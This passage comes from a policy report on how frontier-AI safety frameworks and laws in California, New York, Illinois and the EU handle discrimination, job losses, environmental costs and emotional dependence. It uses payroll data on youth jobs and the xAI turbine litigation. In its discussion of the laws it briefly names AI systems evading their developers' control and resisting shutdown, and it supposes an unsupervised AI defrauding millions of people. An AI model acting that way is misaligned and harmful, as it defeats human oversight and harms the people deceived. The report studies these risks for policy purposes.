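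On 9 June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the EEOC's interpretation of disparate impact was unconstitutional. In October, the EEOC submitted a rule for White House review that would probably withdraw its guidance on adverse impact, including the four-fifths rule. National Law Review's *EEOC Sends OIRA Final Rule Rescinding Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* notes that the existing guidelines remain in force until the final rule takes effect.

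Title VII is still in force. The Justice Department's opinion does not bind courts, and applicants can still sue for disparate impact themselves. Some states are also strengthening their laws. Illinois prohibits employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect, New Jersey's disparate impact rules cover automated hiring tools, and since October 2026 Connecticut has barred employers from citing their use of AI as a defence against discrimination claims. These laws mostly put pressure on employers, who may then demand fairer models from their suppliers.

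But private lawsuits depend on people discovering that they were treated unfairly, and a rejected applicant usually can't see how a model scored anyone else. The EEOC has also proposed to stop requiring employers to keep the data needed to compare selection rates by race and sex, which might reveal a pattern. It is close to abolishing the annual reports in which larger private employers give the race and sex of their workforce, according to Duane Morris' *EEOC Moves To Finalize Elimination Of EEO-1 Reporting* (2026). A developer could test a model with paired résumés without any of these records, and before an employer had used the model to reject anyone.

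## Can frameworks built on model capabilities cover job losses and environmental costs?

A developer can test a model for bias before release because the bias is in the model. Models cause job losses less directly, since an employer has to decide to hire fewer people, but that decision depends partly on what the model can do. Environmental costs come from building and running data centres, and a given amount of computing uses the same electricity however capable the model is.

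In principle, a developer could write a capability threshold for job losses, but no test of a model's abilities would reveal the harm from electricity use or air pollution.

### Entry-level jobs since ChatGPT

The most detailed evidence on jobs comes from US payroll records. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month at firms that use the payroll company ADP. They sorted occupations into five groups by "exposure", meaning how many of an occupation's tasks a language model could help with, as rated in an earlier study.

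Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups. In the other three groups it grew by about 10%. If the exposed occupations had kept pace, they would have had 110 young workers for every 100 at the start, instead of 89:

(110 − 89) ÷ 110 ≈ 19%

Firms hired fewer young people in those occupations, but the rate at which young workers left or lost their jobs fell, so the 19% figure does not mean that 19% of them lost their jobs. Experienced workers in the same occupations showed no comparable gap. Total employment at the firms rose by about 6%, and by about 4% in the most exposed group, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues see no sign of widespread job losses.

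They also used Anthropic's Economic Index, which separates conversations in which Claude does a task for someone from those in which it helps the person do it. Young people's employment fell in occupations where people commonly have Claude do tasks for them, but showed no similar pattern in those where they commonly use it for help. This is what one would expect if AI were replacing junior staff, although the index covers only Claude and cannot show what an employer would have done without it.

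### Remote work and other explanations

David Deming, an economist at Harvard, suspects that remote work, rather than AI, is behind the decline in junior hiring. In OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder to get a* (2026), he points out that the decline began about six months before ChatGPT came out. OPB also describes an analysis by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which found that companies are less likely to hire recent graduates for jobs that people can do remotely, and that AI did not explain the rise in unemployment among younger workers.

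The two explanations are hard to separate because many jobs that people can do from home are also exposed to AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tried to separate them by comparing the most and least exposed groups of occupations while holding other features of the jobs constant. The table gives their results for workers aged 22 to 25, at firms with records going back to 2018.

| What the researchers held constant | Shortfall in the most exposed group, in percentage points |
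|---|---|
| Nothing | 17.9 |
| The occupation's sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 |
| Whether people can do the job remotely | 17.3 |
| How much people in the occupation work from home | 15.2 |
| The share of workers with a college education | 9.1 |
| Interest rates, working from home and education together | 8.0 |

Remote work explains little of the gap in these data. Education explains about half, and the 8 points that remain could be due to chance. Occupations that employ many graduates may have done badly for reasons unrelated to AI. But AI may also be replacing the textbook knowledge that graduates bring to a first job, in which case holding education constant removes part of AI's effect.

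Deming's point about timing is harder to answer. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that occupations more and less exposed to AI were already diverging during the pandemic. They reply that exposed occupations had returned to roughly their earlier relative position by November 2022. Since then, they say, a gap has opened in the other direction and kept widening, long after interest rates peaked. They also warn that the gap is larger in the ADP data than in national surveys, and present their findings as early indicators, not estimates of what AI has caused.

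Unemployment among graduates aged 22 to 27 is a little over 5%, according to Conversable Economist's *the job market for recent college graduates* (2026), which reports no "job apocalypse" but says the gap between their unemployment rate and that of graduates of all ages seems to be widening. Employ America's *Don't blame AI for the rise in recent graduate unemployment* says the job market for recent graduates began to deteriorate before the pandemic, and that only 3.7% of US firms reported using AI in September 2023. EPI's *Class of 2026* reports that unemployment has also risen among young people without degrees, who are much less likely to work in occupations exposed to AI.

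These are good reasons to doubt that AI explains all of the weakness in the market for young workers, but they are weaker evidence that it explains none of it. A graduate who wanted to write software but now works in a shop still counts as employed. *What is really happening to jobs?* (2026), from SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, also cites other studies that found similar effects on the hiring of young workers in exposed jobs in the US and the UK. AI has probably reduced entry-level hiring in some occupations, but nobody can yet say by how much.

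### What a threshold for automation would look like

As with persuasion, job losses may be worth tracking even though AI's effect today is modest. Developers already have some of the tests they would need. OpenAI's GDPval, for example, tests models on the kind of tasks that professionals do for pay, and in 2025 the best systems matched or beat the professionals nearly half the time. OpenAI's High threshold for AI self-improvement also compares the model to a worker, in this case a capable mid-career engineer. A threshold for job losses might be that a model can do most of the tasks in occupations that employ several million people, for less than those people's wages.

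A model could cross that threshold without reducing employment. If AI makes software cheaper to write, a company that needs a fixed amount of software will employ fewer programmers, but lower prices may lead customers to order much more of it. Employment then depends on how much demand grows, which a test of the model can't measure. Anthropic's Economic Index might help measure this, but only after the model is on sale.

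OpenAI tracks biological weapons despite a similar gap between a virology test and an actual attack. The more serious difficulty is deciding what a developer should do once a model crosses the threshold. When GPT-Rosalind-6 reached High in biology, OpenAI could train it to refuse dangerous requests and restrict who could use it. But customers would have little use for a model that refused paid work to prevent job losses. A developer could instead give governments advance notice or release the model gradually, but neither would prevent the harm as refusing to help build a weapon might.

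### The case for making work a safety issue

In *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work*, Hazra, Majumder and Chakrabarty (2025) argue that AI safety focuses too narrowly on harmful content, manipulation and catastrophe, and that job losses belong within the field. They suggest that the greatest immediate risk may be to people's agency and "economic dignity" at work.

Hazra and colleagues argue that competition pushes companies to automate faster than workers can adapt, which harms the workers. They use two standard economic theories of saving to explain why fast automation matters even to people who keep their jobs. In both theories, people even out their spending over their lives by borrowing when they earn little and saving when they earn more, which requires a rough idea of their future income. If AI makes careers unpredictable, people have to plan around what they earn now and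 set money aside as a precaution.

Hazra and colleagues also expect the gains to go mainly to highly skilled workers and owners of capital, while people whose skills a model can copy lose bargaining power. Citing Kulveit and colleagues, they add that replacing human labour could weaken people's control over society, because people get part of their influence from taking part in its institutions. This part of the argument is closest to the existing frameworks, since it describes how people could lose control without any model escaping its developer, but it is also the least tested.

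Hazra and colleagues' evidence of job losses comes partly from Demirci and others, who studied online posts for freelance jobs. Posts for writing and coding fell by 21% after ChatGPT's release, and image-generating models led to a 17% fall in posts for creating images. Freelancers are probably the easiest workers to replace, because a client can just not post the next job. The payroll data show no fall on that scale across the economy, so the drop in freelance work may be an early sign of a broader change, or it may be limited to freelancers.

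An economist might object that much of the economic gain comes from displacement. When a firm needs fewer people to produce the same thing, it can charge less or earn more, and the people it no longer needs can do other work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that earlier waves of technology led to continued employment and rising real wages, but that each wave had its own characteristics. A developer that held back a model because it saved labour would be withholding the main thing its customers want to buy. Governments can also tax, retrain and compensate people, which a developer's safety team cannot do, and no one has given that team a mandate to decide which occupations deserve protection.

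This objection is strong against blocking a release, but much weaker against measuring and giving warning. To handle job losses, governments need to know what the next models will be able to do, and developers know this first. An overall economic gain also doesn't guarantee that anyone compensates the people who lose from it.

Hazra and colleagues disagree with the objection less than their title suggests. They recommend support for displaced workers, royalties for people whose work trains the models, better detection of AI-generated content, and a wider range of people in policymaking. They say these steps require collective action, and most would need legislation. Only some would change how a developer builds or releases a model.

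Developers, too, have mostly treated this as a job for governments. Besides new editions of its Economic Index, Anthropic published policy ideas in October 2025, ranging from retraining grants to taxes on the output of AI models. Governments would have to adopt these ideas, and none was a commitment about how Anthropic would release its own models.

### Do lost wages count as economic damage?

OpenAI's definition of severe harm includes hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage, but does not specify whose losses count. Lost wages could reach that sum without anything like mass unemployment. Suppose that the US had 10 million full-time workers aged 22 to 25 in late 2022, and that each missing job costs someone $50,000 a year. Both numbers are invented. In the ADP data, the two most exposed groups of occupations accounted for about 57% of workers of this age, so if the whole country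 followed the same pattern:

10,000,000 × 0.57 × (1.10 − 0.89) ≈ 1.2 million missing jobs

1.2 million × $50,000 = $60 billion a year

Four years at that rate would cost $240 billion. The true loss is certainly much smaller, because this calculation attributes the entire gap to AI and assumes that nobody who missed out on a job found other work.

Whether such a loss counts as "damage" depends on whether OpenAI subtracts other people's gains from it. An employer who hires one fewer person keeps the $50,000 or passes some of it on to customers. If the firm produces as much as before, the country is no poorer, and it may be richer if the person finds other work. When a cyberattack wrecks a power grid, by contrast, nobody gains a comparable amount. If economic damage means that society has less in total, ordinary automation does not qualify.

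However, developers don't always subtract the gains. Meta's framework covers large-scale fraud, which also moves money from one person to another. A fraudster has no right to the money, whereas an employer is entitled to stop hiring. OpenAI could reasonably exclude lost wages on this basis, but its definition doesn't mention wrongfulness, so it would have to add that condition.

Of the remaining tests, job losses probably pass "net new", because although employers have always automated work, they could not buy competent drafting and programming so cheaply in 2021. Job losses only partly pass the measurability test, because developers can measure whether a model can do the work but not how employers will respond.

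On present evidence, job losses fail the "instantaneous or irremediable" test. They are happening through slower hiring over several years, which gives governments time to respond and young people some chance to change course. But a future model might allow thousands of firms to replace most of their office staff within a few months of its release, and retraining programmes designed for gradual change would then come too late. A threshold could be useful because it could provide warning of such a model before employers bought it.

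### How much electricity does AI use?

The International Energy Agency estimated in April 2025 that data centres had used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, roughly 1.5% of the world's total. It projected that they would use about 945 terawatt-hours in 2030, just under 3%. These figures include data centres that store email or stream films, but the agency expected AI to be the main reason for the growth.

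Developers prefer to report the energy used by a single query, which sounds small. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in June 2025 that an average ChatGPT query used about 0.34 watt-hours, but didn't explain how he got the figure. Two months later Google reported 0.24 watt-hours for the median text prompt to its Gemini assistant, and explained its method. Google counted the energy used by idle machines, cooling and the chips that run the model, but left out the energy used to train the model, carry data over the internet and power users' devices.

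A median for text prompts also doesn't show how much energy the most demanding requests use. Making a video, or working on a programming task for hours, may take far more energy than answering a question. Both figures are from 2025, when people used models for long tasks less often.

A rough calculation shows how little of the industry's electricity these figures may explain. A billion queries a day at Altman's figure would use:

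1,000,000,000 × 0.34 watt-hours = 340 megawatt-hours a day

340 ÷ 24 ≈ 14 megawatts on average

In early 2026, xAI had gas turbines that could supply at least 495 megawatts to one site, or about 35 times as much. Training, longer tasks and spare capacity for future growth presumably account for much of the difference. Total energy use can also rise while the energy per query falls, if people send enough more queries.

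Research on AI and the environment has a similar gap. *The impacts of artificial intelligence on environmental sustainability and human well-being* (Luna Carmeno, Domingos and O'Neill, 2026) reviews 1,291 studies, 523 of them on the environment, and separates three levels of effects. Computing has direct effects, such as the electricity used for training. Other effects come from particular applications, such as a model that helps a power grid waste less electricity. Systemic effects are indirect, as when greater efficiency makes something cheaper and people use more of it.

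Of the environmental studies, 82% presented AI's effects as positive, but 58% of the studies were about applications, many of them designed to help the environment. Among studies of systemic effects, only 53% presented the effects as positive. Fewer than 5% of the environmental studies considered water. The share of positive studies also doesn't establish whether AI saves more energy than it uses.

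The three levels also help explain why capability thresholds fit environmental costs so badly. A more capable model might manage a power grid better, so a capability test could help a developer estimate the environmental benefits of a model's applications. But the model's direct costs depend on the chips it runs on, how they are cooled and where their power comes from.

### xAI's turbines in Memphis and Southaven

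The direct harms can fall heavily on people who live nearby. In June 2024, xAI announced that it would build a supercomputer in Memphis, Tennessee, to train its chatbot Grok, and it began installing gas turbines there soon afterwards. The Southern Environmental Law Center's (SELC) *Inside Memphis’ fight against xAI* gives a timeline of what followed. SELC represents opponents of the project, so its account is partisan.

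In April 2025, SELC had the site photographed from the air and counted 35 turbines. The mayor said only 15 were running, but thermal images later that month showed more than 30 running. In June, SELC gave notice that the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, intended to sue. xAI then removed the turbines it had not sought permits for, and in July the county's health department approved the other 15.

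By then xAI was planning a second data centre in Memphis, Colossus 2, and an affiliate had bought a former power plant site about a mile away in Southaven, Mississippi. In July 2025, Mississippi's environmental regulator told xAI that turbines there would not need permits. It considered them mobile because they were on trailers, and temporary because each would stay for less than a year (Stan, 2026, *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*). xAI began installing turbines in August, and at least 27 were there by April 2026.

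The NAACP sued on 14 April under the Clean Air Act, the main US law on air pollution. It estimates that the 27 turbines could emit about 1,700 tons of smog-forming nitrogen oxides a year, along with 180 tons of fine particles and 19 tons of formaldehyde, which causes cancer. The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive* stresses that these are the plaintiffs' allegations, not findings by the court. The nearest homes are half a mile from the plant and an elementary school is a mile away, according to *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn’t Harm Our Communities* by Earthjustice, which represents the NAACP.

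Two federal agencies have taken positions that favor opposite sides. In January 2026, according to SELC, the Environmental Protection Agency said that even portable or temporary turbines need permits. In June the Justice Department asked the court to dismiss the lawsuit, arguing that it threatened national security by seeking to cut off power to AI that supports military operations (Bloomberg Government's *Trump DOJ Says xAI Gas Turbines Needed for National Security* (2026) quotes the filing).

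Judge Debra Brown rejected the government's request on 19 October and xAI's own motion to dismiss on 30 October. In the second ruling, she found that the turbines were not "mobile sources" exempt from permits and that the state regulator's opinion did not bind the court. She has not decided whether xAI broke the law. At the end of October, she had not yet ruled on the NAACP's request to shut the turbines down while the case continues. On 30 November, the government asked for permission to appeal her refusal to end the case, according to *Feds Seek Appeal On Bid To End NAACP's XAI Pollution Suit* (Setty, 2026).

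Meanwhile, the number of turbines without permits has grown to 69. SpaceX, which bought xAI in February 2026, has agreed with the Mississippi regulator to remove them all by July 2027 and replace them with a permitted 1.2-gigawatt plant, according to Engadget's *SpaceXAI says it will take a year to fully remove unpermitted gas*. The turbines may be gone before the courts make a final ruling on whether they were legal.

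Penalties might not have deterred the company. The NAACP is asking for up to $124,426 a day for each violation. A single violation lasting a year would cost:

$124,426 × 365 ≈ $45 million

xAI has announced an investment of $20 billion in Southaven, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Tried to Shut Down Pollution Lawsuit Against Elon Musk's AI*, so this would be about 0.2% of the project's cost. If the court counted each of the original 27 turbines as a separate violation, the maximum would be about $1.2 billion, which even a company of this size would notice.

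xAI's safety framework covers malicious use and loss of control, so it does not apply to the air pollution that people in Southaven face from the turbines powering the company's data centre. That pollution does not depend on Grok's capabilities, since the turbines would emit just as much if the data centre were forecasting the weather.

### Could environmental costs be severe enough to track?

Environmental costs fail OpenAI's measurability test because no model capability indicates how large they will be, even though electricity use can be measured more precisely than any capability in a system card.

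Environmental costs meet the criterion of irremediability better than most diffuse harms do. Much of the carbon dioxide from a gas turbine stays in the atmosphere for centuries, and nobody can yet remove it cheaply on a large scale. Local air pollution fits the criterion less clearly, because it clears soon after the turbines stop, though some of the illnesses it causes persist.

Severity depends on whose emissions OpenAI would count. A rough estimate could start from the International Energy Agency's projection for 2030 and assume that each kilowatt-hour produces 0.4 kilograms of carbon dioxide and each tonne does $200 of damage. Both assumptions are rough, and economists have long disputed the second.

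945 billion kilowatt-hours × 0.4 kg = 378 million tonnes

378 million × $200 ≈ $76 billion a year

At that rate, all the world's data centres together would do more than $200 billion of damage in three years. A developer responsible for a tenth of their electricity would take more than 26 years to do that much, and no single model is likely to stay in use that long. The local damage is smaller still. A study released by SELC in February 2026 estimated the health damage from the more than 40 turbines then planned for Southaven at tens of millions of dollars. At $50 million per plant, it would take 4,000 plants to reach $200 billion.

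Environmental costs are also hard to fit into the net-new test. Power plants and data centres existed long before 2021, and AI has added more of them. OpenAI's test concerns what frontier AI enables someone to do, whereas the developer itself causes the environmental harm while making its product.

### Rules for a company instead of a model

Since these harms come from a company's operations, a rule for the company would suit them better than a rule for each model. The company rule could keep the frameworks' if-then form but use a different trigger. For example, if a new site needs more than a certain number of megawatts, the developer would first have to publish where the power will come from and how it will affect air quality nearby. A developer could also limit its total emissions and delay building if it was going to exceed that limit.

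A developer could hardly claim that a safety framework can only regulate models, because frameworks already contain some rules that go further. Anthropic's risk reports cover all the models it has released, and protection against theft depends on the security of the whole company. OpenAI restricted its own operations when it stopped many of its Astra workloads in August 2026, although it did so because of a model's hacking abilities.

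It is less clear that a safety framework is the right place for such rules. The people who run it are experts in subjects like virology and computer security. Environmental law already covers power plants, and EU law requires developers of general-purpose models to document their energy use. If companies obey these laws, a similar promise in a safety framework may add little.

The Southaven case weakens this argument, because xAI ran turbines for more than a year before a judge rejected its claim to be exempt. But a voluntary promise to obey the law would have changed nothing, since the state regulator had told xAI that it needed no permits. An effective rule would have had to be quite specific, such as a promise to fit the best available pollution controls to every turbine, whether or not the law required them. Developers that rent computing would also need to extend the promise to their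 suppliers, since they could otherwise meet it by renting more.

A company-wide rule would be less effective against job losses than against air pollution from a developer's own turbines. When a developer switches off its turbines, the people next door breathe cleaner air whatever its competitors do. To address job losses, it could add up how people use all its models and warn governments when automation in an occupation passed a certain level. But its customers decide whom to hire, and if it stopped selling a model to them, they could buy a similar one from a competitor.

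## Which harms does the law make developers assess?

US states with frontier AI laws make developers assess roughly the same dangers that the developers' own frameworks already track. The EU's Code of Practice goes further. Under it, developers must always assess four named risks and also look for others, including risks to mental health, equal treatment, economic security and the environment. China and some US states also have separate rules for companion chatbots.

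### What counts as catastrophic in California

California enacted SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025. It requires large developers to write, publish and follow a framework for managing "catastrophic risk". A developer is large if it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The law applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

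AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces the legal text. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to property or loss of it. The harm must also arise from a single incident in which the model does at least one of the following:

- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
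- acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- evades the control of its developer or user

California's thresholds are far lower than OpenAI's. A chemical attack that killed 60 people would count as catastrophic in California but would not reach the thousands of victims in OpenAI's definition of severe harm. The rest of California's definition, rather than its thresholds, excludes diffuse harms.

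If 60 people took their own lives in a year, each after becoming dependent on the same chatbot, the definition would not cover their deaths. The total would exceed 50, but each death would be a separate incident, and the chatbot would have done none of the things on the list. Job losses and discrimination also fall outside the definition because they result from separate decisions by thousands of employers. Air pollution from a data centre might injure more than 50 people, but it is excluded because the turbines cause it, not anything the model does.

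Fraud is a harder case. Imagine an AI system that, without supervision, tricks people into sending it money:

11,000,000 people × $100 = $1.1 billion

Theft by false pretence is on the list and the total is large enough, so the outcome would depend on whether a court treated the whole campaign as one incident. An earlier version of the bill would have resolved this because it covered damage from "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. Legislators later widened the definition by cutting the required number of victims from 100 to 50, but they also narrowed it by dropping that wording. If a human criminal directed the same fraud, it would probably not count, because the model would be acting under human oversight.

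SB 53 also excludes risks from information that people could get in much the same form from a source other than an AI model. This exclusion resembles OpenAI's net-new test. The law also excludes lawful activity by the federal government, and harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

SB 53 lets developers track harms beyond catastrophic risk and choose their own capability thresholds, but it gives more force to promises about catastrophic risk. It defines a framework as a set of protocols for catastrophic risk, requires the developer to comply with it, and forbids misleading statements about that compliance. If OpenAI promised to limit emotional dependence, the state probably couldn't use SB 53 to enforce that promise. The law therefore widens the gap between tracked harms and omitted ones.

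### New York and Illinois

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, and the act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment replaced the state's own definition of harm with California's (Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, 2026). The list of causes and the exclusions in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) match California's almost word for word. Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* contrasts this focus on catastrophe with most other state AI laws, which deal with bias, discrimination or the deception of consumers.

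Illinois followed in July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, according to JURIST's *Illinois governor enacts legislation holding AI companies accountable for safety risks* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the law's definition "virtually identical" to those of the other two states. The match was deliberate, and CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances* reports that industry lobbyists had urged legislators to help establish a "de facto" national standard. With a common definition, developers don't have to write a different framework for each state, but a harm California left out is now missing from three laws.

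The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), in the version the state's Senate passed, requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The auditor must have expertise in the safety of frontier models and no financial interest in the developer. But the auditor checks whether the developer has met the law's requirements on catastrophic risk, and so would have no reason to ask how the company tests for bias.

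All three states plan regular reviews. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions of frontier models and developers, which determine who the law covers. SB 53 does not require it to do so for the definition of catastrophic risk. From 2028, officials in New York can use annual reports to recommend changes to any part of the act, and the Illinois bill would let officials there do the same from 2029. Officials in either state could propose adding a harm, but legislators would have to agree.

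### The EU's named risks and its wider duty

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) quotes the act's definition of systemic risk, which has three conditions. The risk must be specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale, for example through the many products built on one model.

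This definition sets no minimum for deaths or monetary damage, and it doesn't require the harm to come from a single incident. Its breadth makes it hard to apply, so the act provides for a Code of Practice that explains how developers can comply. Signing the code is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign still has to obey the act.

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the final code, from July 2025, specifies four risks that signatories must assess for every model the chapter covers:

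- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation, meaning the strategic distortion of behaviour or beliefs by targeting large populations or important decision-makers

Signatories must also search for other systemic risks. They start by listing what might go wrong with the model under the five headings in the act, from public health to society as a whole. They must draw on the code's examples, which include public mental health, non-discrimination, economic security and the environment. Each of the four harms missing from most developers' frameworks corresponds to one of these examples. Signatories then examine the nature and likely sources of each risk and decide which ones are systemic.

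At this last step, the code differs sharply from OpenAI's five tests because a slow harm that people could repair can qualify as a systemic risk. The essential characteristics of such a risk are the three in the act's definition. Speed and irreversibility are only "contributing" characteristics, which count in favour of treating a risk as systemic but aren't required.

Of the four harms, job losses probably fit the law's conditions best. They would follow from what the most advanced models can do, affect the whole market and spread through every product that uses those models. Discrimination and emotional dependence fit the condition about high-impact capabilities less well, because weaker models cause them too. GPT-3.5 favoured White job applicants in 2023, and Kirk and colleagues produced attachment in people using a freely available Llama model. Environmental harm fits worst, because it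 doesn't depend on capability.

That condition resembles OpenAI's net-new test, except that the baseline moves, because the EU's definition refers to the most advanced models of the day. A strict reading could exclude a harm because every ordinary chatbot can cause it. The chairs who led the drafting of the chapter favour a strict reading and, in a statement published with the final text, asked the Commission to declare that these obligations apply only to risks specific to the frontier of capabilities. A strict reading would not affect the four specified risks, which signatories have to assess in any case.

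Once a developer identifies a risk, it must test the model, estimate how probable and severe the harm is, and hold back the model until it judges the risk acceptable. For the four specified risks, it must also define measurable tiers based on the model's capabilities, including at least one that the model hasn't reached. For other risks, it may use different criteria if tiers don't suit them, so it could set a limit on emissions or on the attachment a model causes.

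### How discrimination left the compulsory list

Discrimination nearly became a fifth specified risk. Earlier drafts of the code required developers to assess it, but the third draft, from March 2025, moved it to an optional list, according to Tech Policy Press' *Human Rights Are Universal, Not Optional*. That list also included risks to the environment.

*Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), by the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a civil liberties group, describes and disputes the drafters' reasons. The drafters thought the optional risks were better handled by other laws, such as the EU's rules on data protection and online platforms, and by the AI Act's own chapters on AI systems. They also seem to have decided that discrimination doesn't arise specifically from high-impact capabilities.

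CDT replies that the act itself gives harmful bias and discrimination as examples of the risks these models pose. It argues that both a model's reach and its abilities should count, because a biased model does more damage when thousands of products depend on it. It also cites research which found that larger models understood African American English better but were more prejudiced against its speakers. If that holds generally, discrimination can increase as models become more capable.

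The wording of the act supports the drafters more than CDT acknowledges. A risk has to be specific to high-impact capabilities, and the models' reach matters only in deciding whether the risk's impact is significant. The dialect research is the better argument because it starts from the drafters' own premise, but it covers only one kind of prejudice, in models from 2024 or earlier.

CDT is more convincing about the gaps in the other laws. The AI Act's rules on high-risk systems apply to the company that builds, say, a hiring tool. That company must manage the risks it can reasonably reduce through its product's design, but it can't retrain the underlying model. The EU's law on online platforms requires risk assessments only from services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and not every developer runs one.

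Other groups also criticized the draft. 5Rights Foundation's *Joint letter on behalf of Civil Society participants* (2025) warned that developers could refuse to tell their customers about optional risks they had not selected. It also pointed out that outside assessors would check only the risks that developers had identified themselves. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP) said the draft had moved further from the spirit of the act. Not everyone wanted a longer list. Hugging Face's *EU AI Act* (2025) objected to two of the categories that the third draft had kept and raised concerns about its effect on smaller companies.

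The final code partly addressed the critics' objections. It has no optional list, and signatories must draw on the examples, including non-discrimination, when they compile their own lists of risks. But the condition about high-impact capabilities remains, and discrimination did not return to the specified risks. A developer must therefore consider discrimination but can still conclude that it isn't a systemic risk.

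### Who signed, and what the EU enforces

Slaughter and May's *AI Act's new GPAI code out finally* reports that several large developers had said they would not sign the second draft of the code. The eventual signatories included Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, according to extracts from the Commission's page at AI for Less Suffering. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign.

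The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026 (Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*). It can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. So far there is little to learn from enforcement. Two weeks before the powers took effect, signatories and the EU's AI Office were still discussing how to carry out particular measures, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*. The AI Office's reading of developers' reports will determine whether a developer can consider public mental health in a single paragraph or has to show real research.

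The AI Act also addresses one omitted harm directly, by requiring developers of general-purpose models to record each model's known or estimated energy consumption in its technical documentation. Developers who don't know the figure can estimate it from the computing they used. The duty doesn't depend on systemic risk, so the argument about high-impact capabilities doesn't affect it. Some open-source models are exempt.

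But the developer only has to record a model's energy consumption and give the documentation to the AI Office or national authorities when they ask for it. It doesn't have to publish the figure or reduce it. Energy consumption is also a poor measure of local harm. A model trained with power from xAI's unpermitted turbines could have the same figure as one trained with hydroelectric power.

### Laws on companion chatbots

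Some legislators have dealt with emotional dependence by regulating a type of product. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, defines a companion chatbot as one that can meet a person's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. The law exempts bots that a business uses only for customer service. The definition depends on what a system can do, not how a company markets it, so it may well cover general assistants such as ChatGPT.

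Operators must have a protocol to stop the chatbot from producing content that encourages suicide or self-harm, and must refer people in crisis to help. They must disclose that the chatbot is an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise. When they know a user is a minor, they must remind that user at least every three hours to take a break. People injured by a violation can sue. A similar New York law, in effect since November 2025, requires a crisis protocol and regular reminders that the user isn't talking to a human.

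These laws, in the same two states, cover harms that SB 53 and the RAISE Act leave out, and they can apply when only one person is injured. But they mostly concern crises and disclosure, and neither requires a developer to find out before release how much attachment a model causes. It is also doubtful that reminders help, since most people who depend on a chatbot presumably know what it is. Mathias Habib's parents say he used ChatGPT only occasionally until his last months, so a reminder after three hours might never have appeared.

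China's rules on human-like AI services, which took effect in July 2026, address dependence more directly. The Cyberspace Administration of China's December 2025 draft required providers to assess users' emotions and degree of dependence, and to intervene when someone showed extreme emotions or signs of addiction. Providers also had to prompt users to take a break after two hours of continuous use. The draft required companies to measure dependence only in their users, after release. This involves monitoring people's emotions in private conversations, which many users would find intrusive, particularly where the state can demand the data.

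The table compares how these laws treat the four omitted harms.

| Harm | Frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois | EU Code of Practice | More specific law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional dependence | Outside the definition | Signatories must consider public mental health | Companion chatbot laws in California and New York; China's rules on human-like services |
| Discrimination | Outside the definition | Signatories must consider non-discrimination | Anti-discrimination law, which mainly binds employers |
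| Job losses | Outside the definition | Signatories must consider economic security | Employment law, which binds employers |
| Environmental costs | Outside the definition | Signatories must consider the environment | The AI Act's duty to record energy use; laws on air pollution |

### OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework

OpenAI's response to these laws is one example of how a developer responds when legislators name a harm it has left out. On 28 May 2026 OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices meet its legal obligations. It serves as the framework that California requires and as a public summary of the one that the EU's code requires. OpenAI has kept its Preparedness Framework alongside it, with separate definitions.

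The four categories of risk in OpenAI's new document are the EU's four specified risks. Two of them include dangers that OpenAI removed from its main list in April 2025. Harmful manipulation covers much of what OpenAI used to call persuasion, and the weapons category again includes nuclear and radiological threats.

Neither has a threshold. OpenAI sets three tiers each for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. The two upper weapons tiers describe only biological and chemical threats, for the same reasons OpenAI gave in 2025. OpenAI sets no tiers for manipulation and calls its approach to it "exploratory". It estimates the probability and severity of harm for the other three categories, but says it is still in the early stages of working out how to assess manipulation.

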